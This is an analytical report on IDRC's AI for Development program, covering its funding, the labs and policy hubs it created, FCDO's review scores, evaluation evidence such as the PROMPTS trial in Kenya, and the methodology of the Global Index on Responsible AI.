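# The track record and influence of IDRC's AI for Development programs

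## What IDRC has funded and which institutions came of it

The International Development Research Centre (IDRC) is a Crown corporation, a state-owned body with its own board, that Canada set up in 1970 to pay for research in developing countries. It works mostly by giving grants to universities, think tanks and non-profit groups, and has a head office in Ottawa and five regional offices. Its revenue in the year to March 2025 was CAD 286.9 million, according to IDRC's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Parliament supplied 56% of that and donors 42%.

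IDRC's main program on artificial intelligence is Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). Since 2020 it has paid for university research labs, centres that advise governments on AI policy, and small teams that build AI tools for clinics, farms and schools. The program began in Africa and now also works in Asia. IDRC describes this work as support for "responsible AI", meaning AI that is safe, inclusive, rights-based, ethical and sustainable. The program's funders say its grantees contributed to several African governments' AI strategies. Judging that claim first requires knowing how much money the program provided and which grantees existed before they received it.

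### From a white paper to a £63.6 million program

In 2018, a year after Canada announced its national AI strategy, IDRC published the white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Human Development*, which set out a research agenda for ethical and inclusive AI in poorer countries. The paper became the basis for much of the centre's later AI work, according to *Combating inequality with responsible artificial intelligence*, an IDRC overview of its projects.

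The first large program, AI4D Africa, began in December 2020 as a CAD 20 million partnership with Sida, Sweden's aid agency. In 2021 IDRC and Sida put a further CAD 8 million into AI4COVID, a set of eight projects on health systems and pandemic response in Africa, Asia and Latin America. One product was a South African COVID-19 dashboard. AI4D reports more than a million daily users for it, while IDRC reports thousands of daily viewers for official dashboards across sub-Saharan Africa, so figures for reach should be read with caution.

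IDRC followed with smaller programs, putting CAD 2 million into a feminist AI research network in 2021 and CAD 15.5 million into AI for Global Health in 2022. It also started a CAD 3 million project with Canada's foreign ministry to build the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries' AI governance. The second phase of AI4D later absorbed all three, so AI4D's totals now include some projects that began with other funding. Of the 34 projects AI4D counted in its first year under new funding, 15 came from the first phase.

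The second phase runs from April 2024 to March 2029. Its main funder is the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), which announced the partnership with IDRC at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. IDRC has given the size of this phase as CAD 70 million, "more than CAD100 million" and CAD 110 million. The lowest figure dates from the start of the partnership and fits the £38 million (CAD 68 million) announced at Bletchley. In 2024 the UK and Canada announced another £20 million (CAD 35 million) to extend the program to the Indo-Pacific. The two amounts total CAD 103 million, which would account for the "more than CAD100 million" on IDRC's web page about the program, *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. IDRC's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) gives both the CAD 70 million figure and a newer one.

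IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025) gives the CAD 110 million figure without a breakdown. The difference from "more than 100" is most likely due to currency conversion. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the ministry's first annual review of the second phase, gives a total of £63.6 million, with £53 million from FCDO and the rest from IDRC. At the exchange rates in the two announcements, that is about CAD 111 million to CAD 114 million. So "more than 100" and "110" probably describe the same budget, the first as a minimum and the second as a rounded total. However, the announcements add up to only £58 million, and the source of the other £5.6 million is unclear.

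Some of the larger sums cited include money from other donors. The £80 million that the UK government announced at Bletchley included money from the Gates Foundation and the United States, and IDRC's figure of CAD 130 million "over five years" also covers a coalition.

By April 2025, a year into the five-year term, FCDO had paid out £6.5 million, about 12% of its commitment. So most of the second-phase institutions described below had received little money and had little time to work before the funders first reported on them.

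### Which institutions are new

AI4D labs are multidisciplinary AI research groups at public universities, and counts of them vary by source and date. IDRC credits the first phase with three labs on its program page but two in its 2023–24 annual report. At Bletchley, the UK set a target of creating or scaling up at least eight. AI4D has advertised ten on its home page, while FCDO counts twelve in eleven countries. The last two figures differ because FCDO funds ten of the labs, and IDRC alone pays for those in Mali and Burkina Faso.

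Even the twelve ran ahead of events. In the summary of its April 2025 review FCDO wrote that the program had "established" twelve labs, but further on it described the ones in Nigeria and Ethiopia as "soon to be established" and changed the verb for the whole group to "established or expanded". The second verb is the better one. The labs on the project list that AI4D maintains have quite different origins:

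| Country | Lab | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burkina Faso | CITADEL | On its second grant ("CITADEL 2.0"); IDRC money only |
| Ethiopia | Resonance Lab, Addis Ababa University | New; not yet open in April 2025 |
| Ghana | Responsible AI Lab, Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology | First-phase lab, now on its second grant |
| Kenya | Centre for Data Science and AI, Dedan Kimathi University | University centre that AI4D supports as a lab |
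| Mali | RobotsMali AI4D Lab | Grew out of RobotsMali, which already had an IDRC grant; IDRC money only |
| Nigeria | AI4SDG Lab | Not yet open in April 2025; builds on an earlier education hub |
| Rwanda | TAIRI Lab, University of Rwanda | Second-phase grant |
| Senegal | ALIVE Lab; Data Innovation Centre for AI | Senegal's two labs opened in January 2025 |
| South Africa | African Languages Lab; African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | The safety hub dates from October 2025, after FCDO's count |
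| Tanzania | AfriAI Lab | Second-phase grant |
| Uganda | AI for Development Research Lab, Makerere University | Second-phase grant |

The three policy hubs are existing organisations that took on a new line of work, researching and advising on AI policy for one region each. IDRC found them through open calls in the first phase and gave its policy partners between CAD 300,000 and CAD 1.2 million each, according to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*. Research ICT Africa, a think tank, covers Southern Africa. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, covers East Africa and now runs the work as the East African AI Policy Centre. Niyel, an advocacy firm in Senegal, covers the French-speaking countries of West and Central Africa. IDRC also gave a grant to AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, to work on a model AI policy for member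 states.

The African Observatory on Responsible AI is more clearly the program's own creation, though Research ICT Africa ran it in the first phase. Its purpose is to study AI's effects in Africa and to get African positions into global debates. In the second phase it also has funding to coordinate the policy hubs, which had been approaching governments separately.

In an innovation network, a lead institution receives the grant and passes smaller ones to teams that build tools in its field. FCDO lists three for Africa: one on farming and food run from Kenya, one on maternal, sexual and reproductive health run from Uganda, and one on gender run from Senegal. IDRC had already started other health networks with other money, including hubs in Pakistan, Argentina and Lebanon and a group working on epidemics. For these, FCDO mostly added money to existing projects. At the African Centre for Technology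 Studies in Kenya, the program paid for a new unit that mentors innovators on responsible AI. The unit took on 13 innovators in its first year.

Two further investments address the labs' shared shortages of data and computing power. FCDO and the Gates Foundation agreed to put £8 million into an African languages hub to produce data for speech and text systems. At the G7 summit in June 2025, IDRC announced CAD 1.5 million for computing power, a modest sum for hardware and cloud time across a program of this size.

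The newest body, the Asia AI4D Observatory, started in February 2026 with three years of funding and has no track record to assess yet. Four existing organisations lead it: LIRNEasia, the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia. *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) describes a first year of mapping and benchmarking, with engagement with governments in the second and third.

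### The lab at KNUST

The Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST), in Ghana, has the longest record of any AI4D lab. It began in the first phase and expanded into energy, food security and women's participation in technology with a second-phase grant. FCDO and IDRC then gave it a separate grant to coordinate the other labs.

The lab trains master's and doctoral students, teaches coding to women from other fields, and has set up robotics clubs at four secondary schools. In the year to March 2025 it produced three datasets: recordings of Ghanaian English accents, annotated photographs of diseased crop leaves, and measurements from a pilot site that grows crops under solar panels. Seventeen of its researchers were working on devices for people with disabilities, including an AI-enabled wheelchair.

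Other funders have since supported the lab. It has run projects with Google and the French embassy, including one to develop a framework for responsible AI, and the embassy later gave it €1.03 million for work on agriculture, health, energy and education. FCDO's office in Ghana separately funds more of the lab's policy work. The lab's head, Jerry John Kponyo, had previously contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy. FCDO cites the French grant as evidence of good value for money and as a sign that outsiders respect the lab's work.

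An output is what a program delivers, such as a lab, a dataset or a trained student, while an outcome is a change that follows from it, such as a new law or better care for patients. FCDO sets six outputs and two outcomes for AI4D. The first outcome is responsible AI policy, which FCDO measures by the number of African and Asian countries that raise their score on the Global Index. The second is the spread of useful innovations, and extra money raised counts towards it.

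FCDO used to count policies "informed by AI4D evidence" as an outcome. It now counts them as an output, reasoning that AI4D money contributes strongly to them. This has some logic, since a grantee can supply evidence and a government can still write a poor law. But it also means that a government's policy can appear in the tables as something the program delivered.

The other distinction is between contribution and attribution. AI4D contributed to a result if a grantee played a real part in it, but the result is attributable to AI4D only if it would not have happened without the grant. AI4D's contribution to the French funding is hard to dispute, because the lab that received it started with AI4D money. Attribution is harder to establish. Without AI4D, the embassy might have funded another group at KNUST, or the same researchers under a different name, and FCDO offers no comparison with similar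 university groups that had no AI4D grant. The €1.03 million does show that at least one other donor was willing to trust the lab with a large sum, which most of the labs cannot yet show.

### Losing one funder and leaning on another

Since 2023 the main donors in this field have coordinated their spending through the AI4D Funders Collaborative, which IDRC and FCDO convene. Its current members are IDRC, FCDO, Germany's development ministry and the Gates Foundation. In early 2024 IDRC still listed the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) among its funding partners. USAID had supported the launch of the first Global Index, and it had promised to co-fund the computing initiative before the US government restructured the agency. AI4D lost a partner when USAID left, but its core budget never depended on USAID.

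FCDO supplies 83% of the second phase's funding, and the UK is cutting aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027, as Cooper (2026), then foreign secretary, set out in *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27*. ICAI, Britain's aid watchdog, estimates in *UK aid spending set to fall by around 42%* that total UK aid will fall by about 42%. FCDO's Global Tech directorate, whose budget matters most for AI4D, is allocated £70 million over the three years to March 2029 (£24 million, £22 million and £24 million). Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, compares this with the £53 million commitment to AI4D.

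The £53 million covers five years and the £70 million only three, so the two can't be compared directly. After the first year, FCDO had £46.5 million left to pay. If that is spread evenly, about £35 million falls within the three years of the new allocation, which is half the directorate's total. Vota arrives at roughly the same share, but he could not confirm that AI4D sits in that directorate and thinks it may belong to a research budget. That is plausible, because FCDO placed its newest AI program, which funds scientific research with AI and builds on AI4D, in its research and technology portfolio, according to FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*.

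There is no sign so far that FCDO has cut AI4D itself. Vota was still using the £53 million figure in September 2026, and *AI for Development*, the program's entry in FCDO's public register, lists it as under way. But the funding is not guaranteed. Cooper told Parliament that all future plans were "subject to revision", and most of the money was still unpaid at the last published count.

Cuts to UK country budgets will probably affect the AI4D labs indirectly. Kenya, Tanzania and Rwanda all host labs, and the annual UK allocation to each will fall to £5 million by 2028–29, according to ICAI's *UK aid spending to 2029*. AI4D does not appear to draw on those budgets, but the KNUST lab's extra policy money came from an FCDO country office, and labs elsewhere will find similar follow-on grants harder to get.

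IDRC has become more exposed to such decisions over the life of the program. Its donor income rose from CAD 56.9 million in 2020–21 to CAD 120.3 million in 2024–25, while its money from Parliament grew only slightly, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report of the Auditor General of Canada to the Board of Governors* (2026). The same audit found that IDRC's board had too few members to hold a valid meeting for about five months in 2025. Management, not the board, approves individual grants, but much of the board's oversight lapsed. The finance and audit committee continued work that needed no board resolution, while the other committees stopped functioning.

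The current agreement ends in March 2029. FCDO's July 2026 development policy lists humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature as its spending priorities, but not digital work. Unless that changes, labs that opened in 2025 will have about four years to find other funders, as KNUST has begun to do.

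## What monitoring and outside evaluations show

FCDO gave the program an A+ in April 2025, in its first annual review of the second phase. The next review was due in April 2026 but does not appear to be public. In a September 2026 article for ICTworks, Vota mentions an A+ for the latest published review, which is most likely the 2025 one.

FCDO's scale runs from A++ to C. An A means a program met expectations, an A+ that it moderately exceeded them and an A++ that it substantially exceeded them. Staff grade each output and combine the grades by weight. FCDO gave AI4D an A++ for helping researchers influence policy, which counts for 23% of the total. It gave an A+ for research evidence (23%), labs and networks (23%), new AI tools (18%) and datasets (13%). The sixth output, helping proven tools spread, had no targets in the first year and a weight of zero.

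FCDO's program lead and program manager led the review, and the portfolio lead from the same team checked it. So the score is a manager's assessment of progress against the program's own targets, not an independent judgement.

### Results against targets

| Measure | Target | Result, year to March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labs and networks | 25 | 28 |
| Graduate students supported | 10 | 19 |
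| People trained in gender, equality, disability and inclusion | 85 | 85 |
| New or updated datasets | 3 | 6 |
| Dataset downloads | 400 | 513, all from the KNUST lab in Ghana |
| AI innovations in health | 47 | 57 |
| Working papers and conference proceedings | 10 | 19 |
| Events supported | 10 | 27 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | None | 2 |
| Research-quality ratings | None | 0 |
| Innovations scaled | None | 1 |
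| People reached by innovations | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Most of these figures count activity, and some of the grades are based on very little evidence. FCDO's second output, which it calls "high-quality" evidence, makes up almost a quarter of the overall score, but the only measure with a target was the number of working papers and conference proceedings. IDRC had not yet rated any of the program's papers using Research Quality Plus, its method for assessing scientific rigour and other aspects of research quality, because many came out late in the year.

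The grade for new AI tools has a similar problem, because FCDO tracks tools in five fields but set a target only for health, where IDRC already had networks running. The program recorded one tool for agriculture, one for gender, disability and inclusion, and none for education or climate. FCDO says it took longer than expected to find the right approach and partners for education, climate and disability.

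The figure of 28 labs and networks is also hard to reconstruct. FCDO itemises 22, including two labs that had not opened.

Several results equal their targets exactly: the 85 people trained, the 1,100 people reached, and grantees' 22 engagements with senior policymakers, 11 policies informed and £950,000 raised. FCDO wrote that it had set no outcome targets for the first year and was only establishing baselines, so the "targets" for people reached and money raised were probably the results themselves. The even split of the 1,100 into 550 men and 550 women must be an assumption, since FCDO had no breakdown by sex.

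The other matches are harder to explain. Three exact matches on unrelated counts make it more likely that staff set some targets when they already had a good idea of the results, although a target of 85 could be the planned size of a training scheme. The document listing the targets was still awaiting publication in April 2025, so outsiders could not check this. Other targets were clearly too low. For example, policymakers took part in research 66 times against a target of 20. FCDO recommended more realistic targets for research papers.

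FCDO responds to most of this by saying that 2024–25 was a year for building the program. That is a fair explanation for the missing outcomes, since peer review is slow, a new lab cannot produce graduates in a few months, and FCDO did not expect to scale anything in the first year. But it also means the A+ mainly shows that IDRC set up projects on schedule, and FCDO sometimes claims more than that. To justify continuing the program, FCDO cites "the successful scaling of responsible AI innovations", although the only scaled innovation was already large before the second phase began.

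The defence that the program was still starting up is also weaker for work carried over from the first phase. Nearly half of the program's projects came from that phase, as did the tools that reached the 1,100 people. IDRC credits the first phase with nearly 100 locally led innovations, but FCDO counted one as scaled four years after the phase began.

On value for money, FCDO cites savings from reusing structures from the first phase. It reports that 86% of its spending in the year went on research and dissemination, but gives no cost per lab, student or tool to compare with other programs.

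### The evaluation of the first phase

In January 2023 IDRC invited bids to evaluate the first phase, then just over two years old. The tender, *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023), capped the cost at CAD 110,000, about half a percent of the program's budget, and scheduled the work for March to October. The results were meant to help IDRC and Sida decide whether to keep funding AI4D and how to design a second phase.

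The proposed questions covered skills, AI tools, policy, women's leadership, linguistic and other diversity, and IDRC's own management. Most were about how well the program was "positioned" to achieve something. For example, evaluators were to ask whether grantees were influencing policy "or positioned to influence" it. This makes sense for a young program, but an evaluator could answer favourably without finding that any policy had changed.

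IDRC set sensible rules to keep the evaluators independent. Bidders had to declare that they had no conflict of interest, and IDRC could exclude anyone who had helped design, run or oversee the program, who expected to apply for its money during the evaluation, or who had a stake in the findings. The evaluators would have access to internal documents and grantee reports, and would collect their own data, mostly online. The program had 16 grants and about 40 core institutions, according to IDRC's *Questions and Answers* (2023), a note to bidders. IDRC would introduce the evaluators to these partners, but it also wanted views from people outside the program. It did not ask for a comparison with similar groups that had no grant, and CAD 110,000 was very unlikely to cover one.

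The tender does not include the winner's name. According to FCDO, IDRC commissioned the consultancy Genesis Analytics in early 2024 to evaluate the first phase. This may be the tendered contract running late, or a new one. The UK had already announced its partnership with IDRC in November 2023, so the evaluation came too late to inform the decision to have a second phase, though it could still shape that phase.

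The full evaluation does not appear to be public, so outsiders depend on FCDO's few paragraphs about its conclusions, and FCDO was already paying for AI4D's next phase. Genesis Analytics' *AI in Africa* (2024) is public, but it covers the continent's AI market and needs, with estimates such as USD 2.9 trillion of added economic value by 2030. Besides evaluating the program, Genesis helped write AI4D's *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa*. This other role is a further reason to publish the evaluation, though it doesn't mean the evaluation was biased.

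According to FCDO, the evaluation praised AI4D as an early investor in African AI and a champion of its ethical use, and noted its commitment to including women and marginalised groups. The criticisms are more useful, though FCDO mixes the evaluators' findings with its own lessons. Grantees needed closer links with each other, companies and governments. The program needed to pay more attention to demand for the skills and tools it was producing, share knowledge better and communicate its impact. The most serious criticism is that there were gaps in putting responsible AI principles into practice, because those principles distinguish AI4D from an ordinary technology fund.

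IDRC responded by funding coordination among the labs and among the policy hubs, as well as the mentoring unit in Kenya. It also hired two consultancies, Gender at Work and Ladysmith, to help grantees put inclusion into practice. FCDO explicitly credits the evaluation with one further change, which is that innovation networks now research AI in their field as much as they support new tools. It is not known whether any of this has worked. The mentoring unit had already needed to change its format after feedback, and it redesigned a scholarship call because few women with disabilities applied.

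Other reviews from the period came from people closer to the program. The African Technology Policy Studies Network runs AI4D's farming and food network, and its executive director wrote the network's mid-term review for IDRC after a June 2023 meeting in Kigali (Ozor, 2024, *AfricAI Conference 2023 Participation and Mid-Term Review and Evaluation Report*). Such a review can help a manager follow small projects, but the manager also has an interest in the projects looking good.

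AI4D also commissioned case studies from the consultancy Caribou Digital, which published them in September 2024. Caribou interviewed eight organisations, including three IDRC grantees: Jacaranda Health; RobotsMali, which uses AI to make schoolbooks in local languages; and a group that tracked COVID-19 in South Africa. Because the brief was to document promising projects with measurable impact, the studies can show how successful teams work but not how often AI4D's projects succeed.

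### Whether the tools work

The best evidence on any AI4D-supported tool concerns PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. It is run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health and is the one scaled innovation in FCDO's count. Women receive appointment reminders and advice timed to their pregnancy, and can text questions back. Software sorts the questions by topic and urgency, answers about 86% of them automatically and passes the rest to trained staff.

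*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in 40 health facilities across eight counties. Facilities in one group invited women to enrol in PROMPTS, and those in the other did not. The researchers recruited 6,139 women and interviewed them by phone late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after birth. About 85% of women in the group invited to enrol reported receiving messages, compared with 9% in the other group.

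The researchers combined the answers into six indices and measured the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much women's scores vary. The p-values below account for testing several indices, and values under 0.05 conventionally count as significant. The main analysis adjusts for differences between the women, such as age and schooling, and between the facilities. A simpler analysis adjusts only for the number of births at each facility.

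| Index | Effect in standard deviations (main analysis) | p-value, main analysis | p-value, simpler analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Preparation for birth | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| Routine care | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.166 |
| Care for danger signs | 0.04 | 0.096 | 0.267 |
| Newborn care | 0.09 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Content of postnatal care | 0.06 | 0.043 | 0.229 |

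These effects are small. An improvement of 0.08 standard deviations would move a woman from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. Only the results for knowledge and newborn care are significant in both analyses. The clearest practical gain was in postnatal visits. In the PROMPTS group, 48% of women had the recommended number, compared with 41% in the other group. The service costs about 74 US cents per woman by Jacaranda's estimate, so even small benefits may be worth paying for.

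The service had no significant effect on the index for danger signs, such as heavy bleeding, although one of its main aims is to get women to seek care for them. The women reported all the outcomes themselves, and the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

AI4D claims much more for PROMPTS than the trial found. Its *PROMPTS* page credits the service with a 20% increase in attendance at prenatal checkups and a doubling in the use of family planning after birth. In the trial, the average number of prenatal visits rose by about 2%, which was not significant. The share of women with at least four visits rose by about three percentage points, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The share of women with whom a health worker discussed family planning rose from 53% to 61%, but the trial did not measure whether women used it. An earlier trial of a precursor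 to PROMPTS, with fewer than 1,000 women at three facilities, did find more use of family planning and may be the source of AI4D's claim. The newer, much larger trial is a better guide to the service as it now runs.

The trial has another limitation as evidence for AI4D. Vatsa and colleagues tested the whole service and could not separate the effect of the AI helpdesk from that of the scheduled messages and reminders, which need no AI, so the AI may have contributed little to the gains.

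PROMPTS also predates the program. Jacaranda developed it in 2017, according to *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, a study of its use in Nairobi's informal settlements. By November 2021, when the trial began, more than 750,000 women had enrolled. IDRC has since supported a 24-month project on using AI to identify women at higher risk because of factors like income, literacy or location. The trial did not test this use of AI. By February 2025 the service had three million registered mothers and received about 12,000 questions a day, according to IDRC. Other donors have also contributed to its growth, including the Rockefeller Foundation, which is helping to pay for pilots in Eswatini, Ghana and Nigeria. AI4D can reasonably claim to have helped improve PROMPTS, but not to have created it or caused the benefits found in the trial.

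FCDO seems to have counted cautiously, since its figure of 1,100 people reached excludes the millions of PROMPTS users. It attributes the 1,100 to the maternal and sexual health network in Africa, whose first tools were mostly chatbots. One of them, BESHTE, has been used by about 500 students and gives young Kenyans information about HIV testing in English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang. FCDO reports no effect on testing or infections. The network now plans to build a single, more capable assistant, and IDRC expects the network to have scaled AI tools in five African countries by the end of its project.

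For most other tools, the evidence covers only technical performance. A team at KNUST trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats to tell species apart, and FCDO reports a success rate of 92%. This is promising, because identifying species by sound could be cheaper than trapping and examining the insects. But the 92% measures how well the model sorts recordings. The model would improve health only if it worked in noisy places, health officials acted on its output, and their actions reduced disease. FCDO offers no evidence on any of these steps and does not explain how the team tested the model.

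An air-quality project in South Africa has got further, installing 30 sensors, at about US$100 each, that send readings to the government's monitoring system. The team planned to add another 120 by the end of 2025. FCDO describes the network as "successfully scaled" but does not include it in its count of scaled innovations. Leaving it out seems more accurate, because a network of 30 sensors is still a pilot.

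AI4D's funders have recognised the shortage of evidence, and in September 2025 they launched the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. Their partners are Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation, and two research groups, IDinsight and J-PAL, which specialises in randomized trials of social programs. J-PAL (2025) gives the alliance's budget as £2.75 million, within a wider USD 7.5 million collaboration with Google.org. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* gives a similar figure of over CAD 5 million. IDRC's own grant is CAD 1.37 million over 40 months, according to its *Evaluating artificial intelligence for development use cases*. The money is for experiments to test which AI tools work and for whom, training for African and Asian researchers, and advice to governments.

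No trial results have appeared yet. J-PAL runs the related trials through a fund, Project AI Evidence. Google.org paid for the fund's first round, which supported four randomized trials and four pilots in seven countries. J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good* describes studies of a handheld device for detecting silent heart attacks in India, an app that advises Ugandan coffee farmers, AI guidance for teachers in India and Kenya, and job matching in France. J-PAL presents none of the four as an AI4D tool. The AI Evidence Playbook that J-PAL launched in India in February 2026 draws on existing trials, according to J-PAL's *March 2026 Global Monthly Newsletter* (2026).

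J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence* (2025) opened a second round in December 2025 for researchers in J-PAL's network and PhD students. Researchers who choose to work with AI4D's grantees could test them in this round. AI4D also lists a project to build evaluation into its own investments from the start, and its *Getting to scale* describes another project on how PROMPTS spread through Kenya's public health system.

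## The Global Index on Responsible AI as product and yardstick

The Global Index on Responsible AI, which FCDO uses to judge AI4D's effect on policy, is itself a product of the program. It scores countries out of 100 on what their governments and civil society do to promote responsible AI.

### Who makes it and who pays

The index comes from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank that Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded in early 2024. Two years later it had a team of 13. AI4D funds three of its main projects: the index, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, and the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Center leads with the University of Cape Town. The Center also works with Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

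IDRC, the Canadian government and USAID funded the 2024 edition, and IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* also credits France, through the Paris Peace Forum. IDRC and FCDO funded the 2026 edition with a grant through AI4D, and the Canadian government and a Latin American development bank contributed some further money.

### From evidence to a score

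For each country, a local researcher looks for evidence on a fixed list of topics. The first edition, described in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), covered 19 topics, such as data protection, gender equality and public procurement. The researcher answered 98 questions on each topic, or 1,862 in all, and a central team checked the answers.

The questions covered three "pillars": government frameworks (laws, policies and strategies), government actions, and the work of universities, companies and civil society. The Center scored each topic on each pillar from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores for each pillar. It then adjusted the averages using World Bank and Freedom House ratings of matters like the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression, and combined them into one weighted score.

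Georgia's 2024 result makes the last step concrete. Its pillar scores were 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for government actions and 16.69 for work outside government, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results*. Its overall score was 17.83, which fits weights of 40%, 40% and 20%:

0.4 × 28.30 + 0.4 × 7.93 + 0.2 × 16.69 = 17.83

The Center changed this structure for the second edition. Topics now fall into five groups, and the pillars are AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. The policy pillar separates whether a law or strategy exists from whether it has been implemented, for example through a budget, an oversight body or a public program.

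Nigeria, the highest-ranked African country in 2026, shows what the index counts as evidence. Its Data Protection Act of 2023 requires a parent's consent to process a child's data and prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing. A 2025 directive adds further safeguards. In its national AI strategy, the government promises AI literacy programs and teacher training, and it already runs a scheme that trains young people in machine learning. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) lists these among the strengths the Center found.

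Nigeria scored 63.45 for trust and safety but only 23.65 for the use of AI in public services, according to Ground News' *Africa*. The difference is plausible, since a data protection law does not by itself make a government disclose which algorithms it uses. Nigeria's total across all five groups was 45.93, which placed it 38th.

Both editions mostly measure what governments have adopted and started, and provide much less information about how AI affects people. Adams and colleagues state that the first edition did not measure whether AI systems met responsible AI standards or assess the quality of the policies it counted. A high score does not rule out harmful uses. Kenya and Ghana are among Africa's top five in 2026, yet the Center documented cases of "unacceptable-risk" AI in both.

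### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | 138, including 41 in Africa | 135, including 39 in Africa |
| Period covered | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
| Structure | 19 topics in three groups | Five groups of indicators |
| Pillars | Government frameworks; government actions; non-state actors | AI policy and its implementation; civil society engagement; enabling conditions |
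| First place | Netherlands, above 75 | Norway, 74.66 |

The average score in 2026 was about 35 worldwide, 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Africa had the lowest regional average, at 22. Only six of the 39 African countries in the index scored above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

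The average number of topics that national frameworks covered nonetheless rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The Center emphasises that growth was faster in the South (88% against 35%), but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

Much of the new policy is also weak. The Center counts a case each time a country has a framework on a topic, and found 170 cases in Africa. Only 21% were legally binding, which is about 36 cases, or fewer than one per country. The share implemented ranged from 66% of frameworks on labour and skills to 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. This weakness matters for AI4D because the national strategies its grantees help with are usually not binding.

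Progress also varied widely by topic. The number of countries with a framework on gender and AI rose from 24 to 55, although only 24 of the 55 showed any evidence of implementing it. The number with a framework on protecting workers rose only from 33 to 39.

### Citations and claims of influence

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that nine UNESCO reports on countries' readiness for ethical AI cite the index. However, UNESCO had appointed the Center's own observatory to lead the assessments in those nine countries, so these citations are much closer to self-citation than to outside recognition. UNESCO's report on women and ethical AI, which draws on the index's gender findings, is better evidence.

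Later citations are more varied. In the year to February 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance counted more than 30 publications that referred to the index, including work from UNDP, the OECD, UNICEF and the governments of New Zealand and Australia. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, used the index's figures on public-sector AI skills in its 2024 ranking of governments' readiness for AI. A Latin American AI index uses the scores in its governance section, though its makers had collaborated on the first edition of the Global Index. Researchers evidently find the data useful, but citations are weak evidence that the index changed anyone's decisions.

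The Center makes a stronger claim about two countries, saying the data "informed" Kenya's draft AI strategy and Colombia's draft AI policy. The East-West Management Institute (EWMI), a partner in the index, repeats this in *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*. Neither organisation identifies a provision that either government added or changed because of the data. So far the evidence comes from the index's makers, not from the two governments. Officials quite likely used the data as background, but there is little reason yet to believe it altered either draft.

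The clearest public use of the index by a government is in Nigeria. Canice reports in *Nigeria Tops Africa in Responsible AI Governance Index* that Bosun Tijani, the minister for digital affairs, called the 2026 result "a testament to Nigeria's deliberate efforts". Ministers who boast about a ranking have some reason to protect it, which could help reformers but could also encourage governments to publish strategies that score well and change little. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian campaign group, expected the same result to strengthen the case for a comprehensive AI law.

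### The index as a measure of AI4D's success

In its 2025 review, FCDO predicted higher scores in the countries where AI4D works. It also expected its count of African and Asian countries with improved scores to show a positive result in the review for 2026–27, but no such count appears to be public yet.

Scores from the two editions are not comparable, so a simple count would be misleading. Nigeria was 80th in 2024 with a score of 7.21, and South Africa was 77th in 2026 with 29.68. Both were slightly below the middle of the table, but South Africa's score was about four times Nigeria's. Real progress could explain part of the difference, but the average number of topics covered in the Global South did not double, and scores at the top fell slightly. The redesign most likely raised low scores and compressed the scale.

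The change in how the index treats institutions may have contributed. In 2024, the Center adjusted every pillar using ratings of corruption, the rule of law and similar conditions, which could lower a country's whole score. In 2026, enabling conditions are a separate pillar. If this replaced the adjustment, countries with weak institutions would have gained points without changing any AI policy.

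FCDO could therefore find that most African and Asian countries "improved", including many where AI4D did nothing. To avoid this, the Global Center on AI Governance would need to recalculate the 2024 scores using the 2026 method, at least for the indicators that appear in both. It has the data to try. It promised comparisons over time in its *Open Call* (2025) for a new website, and the comparison of topics covered is a first step.

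A stretched scale doesn't distort rankings, though a changed set of indicators still can. Nigeria's rise of 42 places is too large to dismiss. It also climbed in the Oxford Insights ranking, from 103rd in 2023 to 72nd of 195 countries in 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *Nigeria Jumps 31 Places in Oxford AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026). This supports the case that Nigeria improved, though Oxford Insights has drawn on the Center's data before. Nigeria has probably made real progress, but much less than the jump in its score from 7 to 46 suggests.

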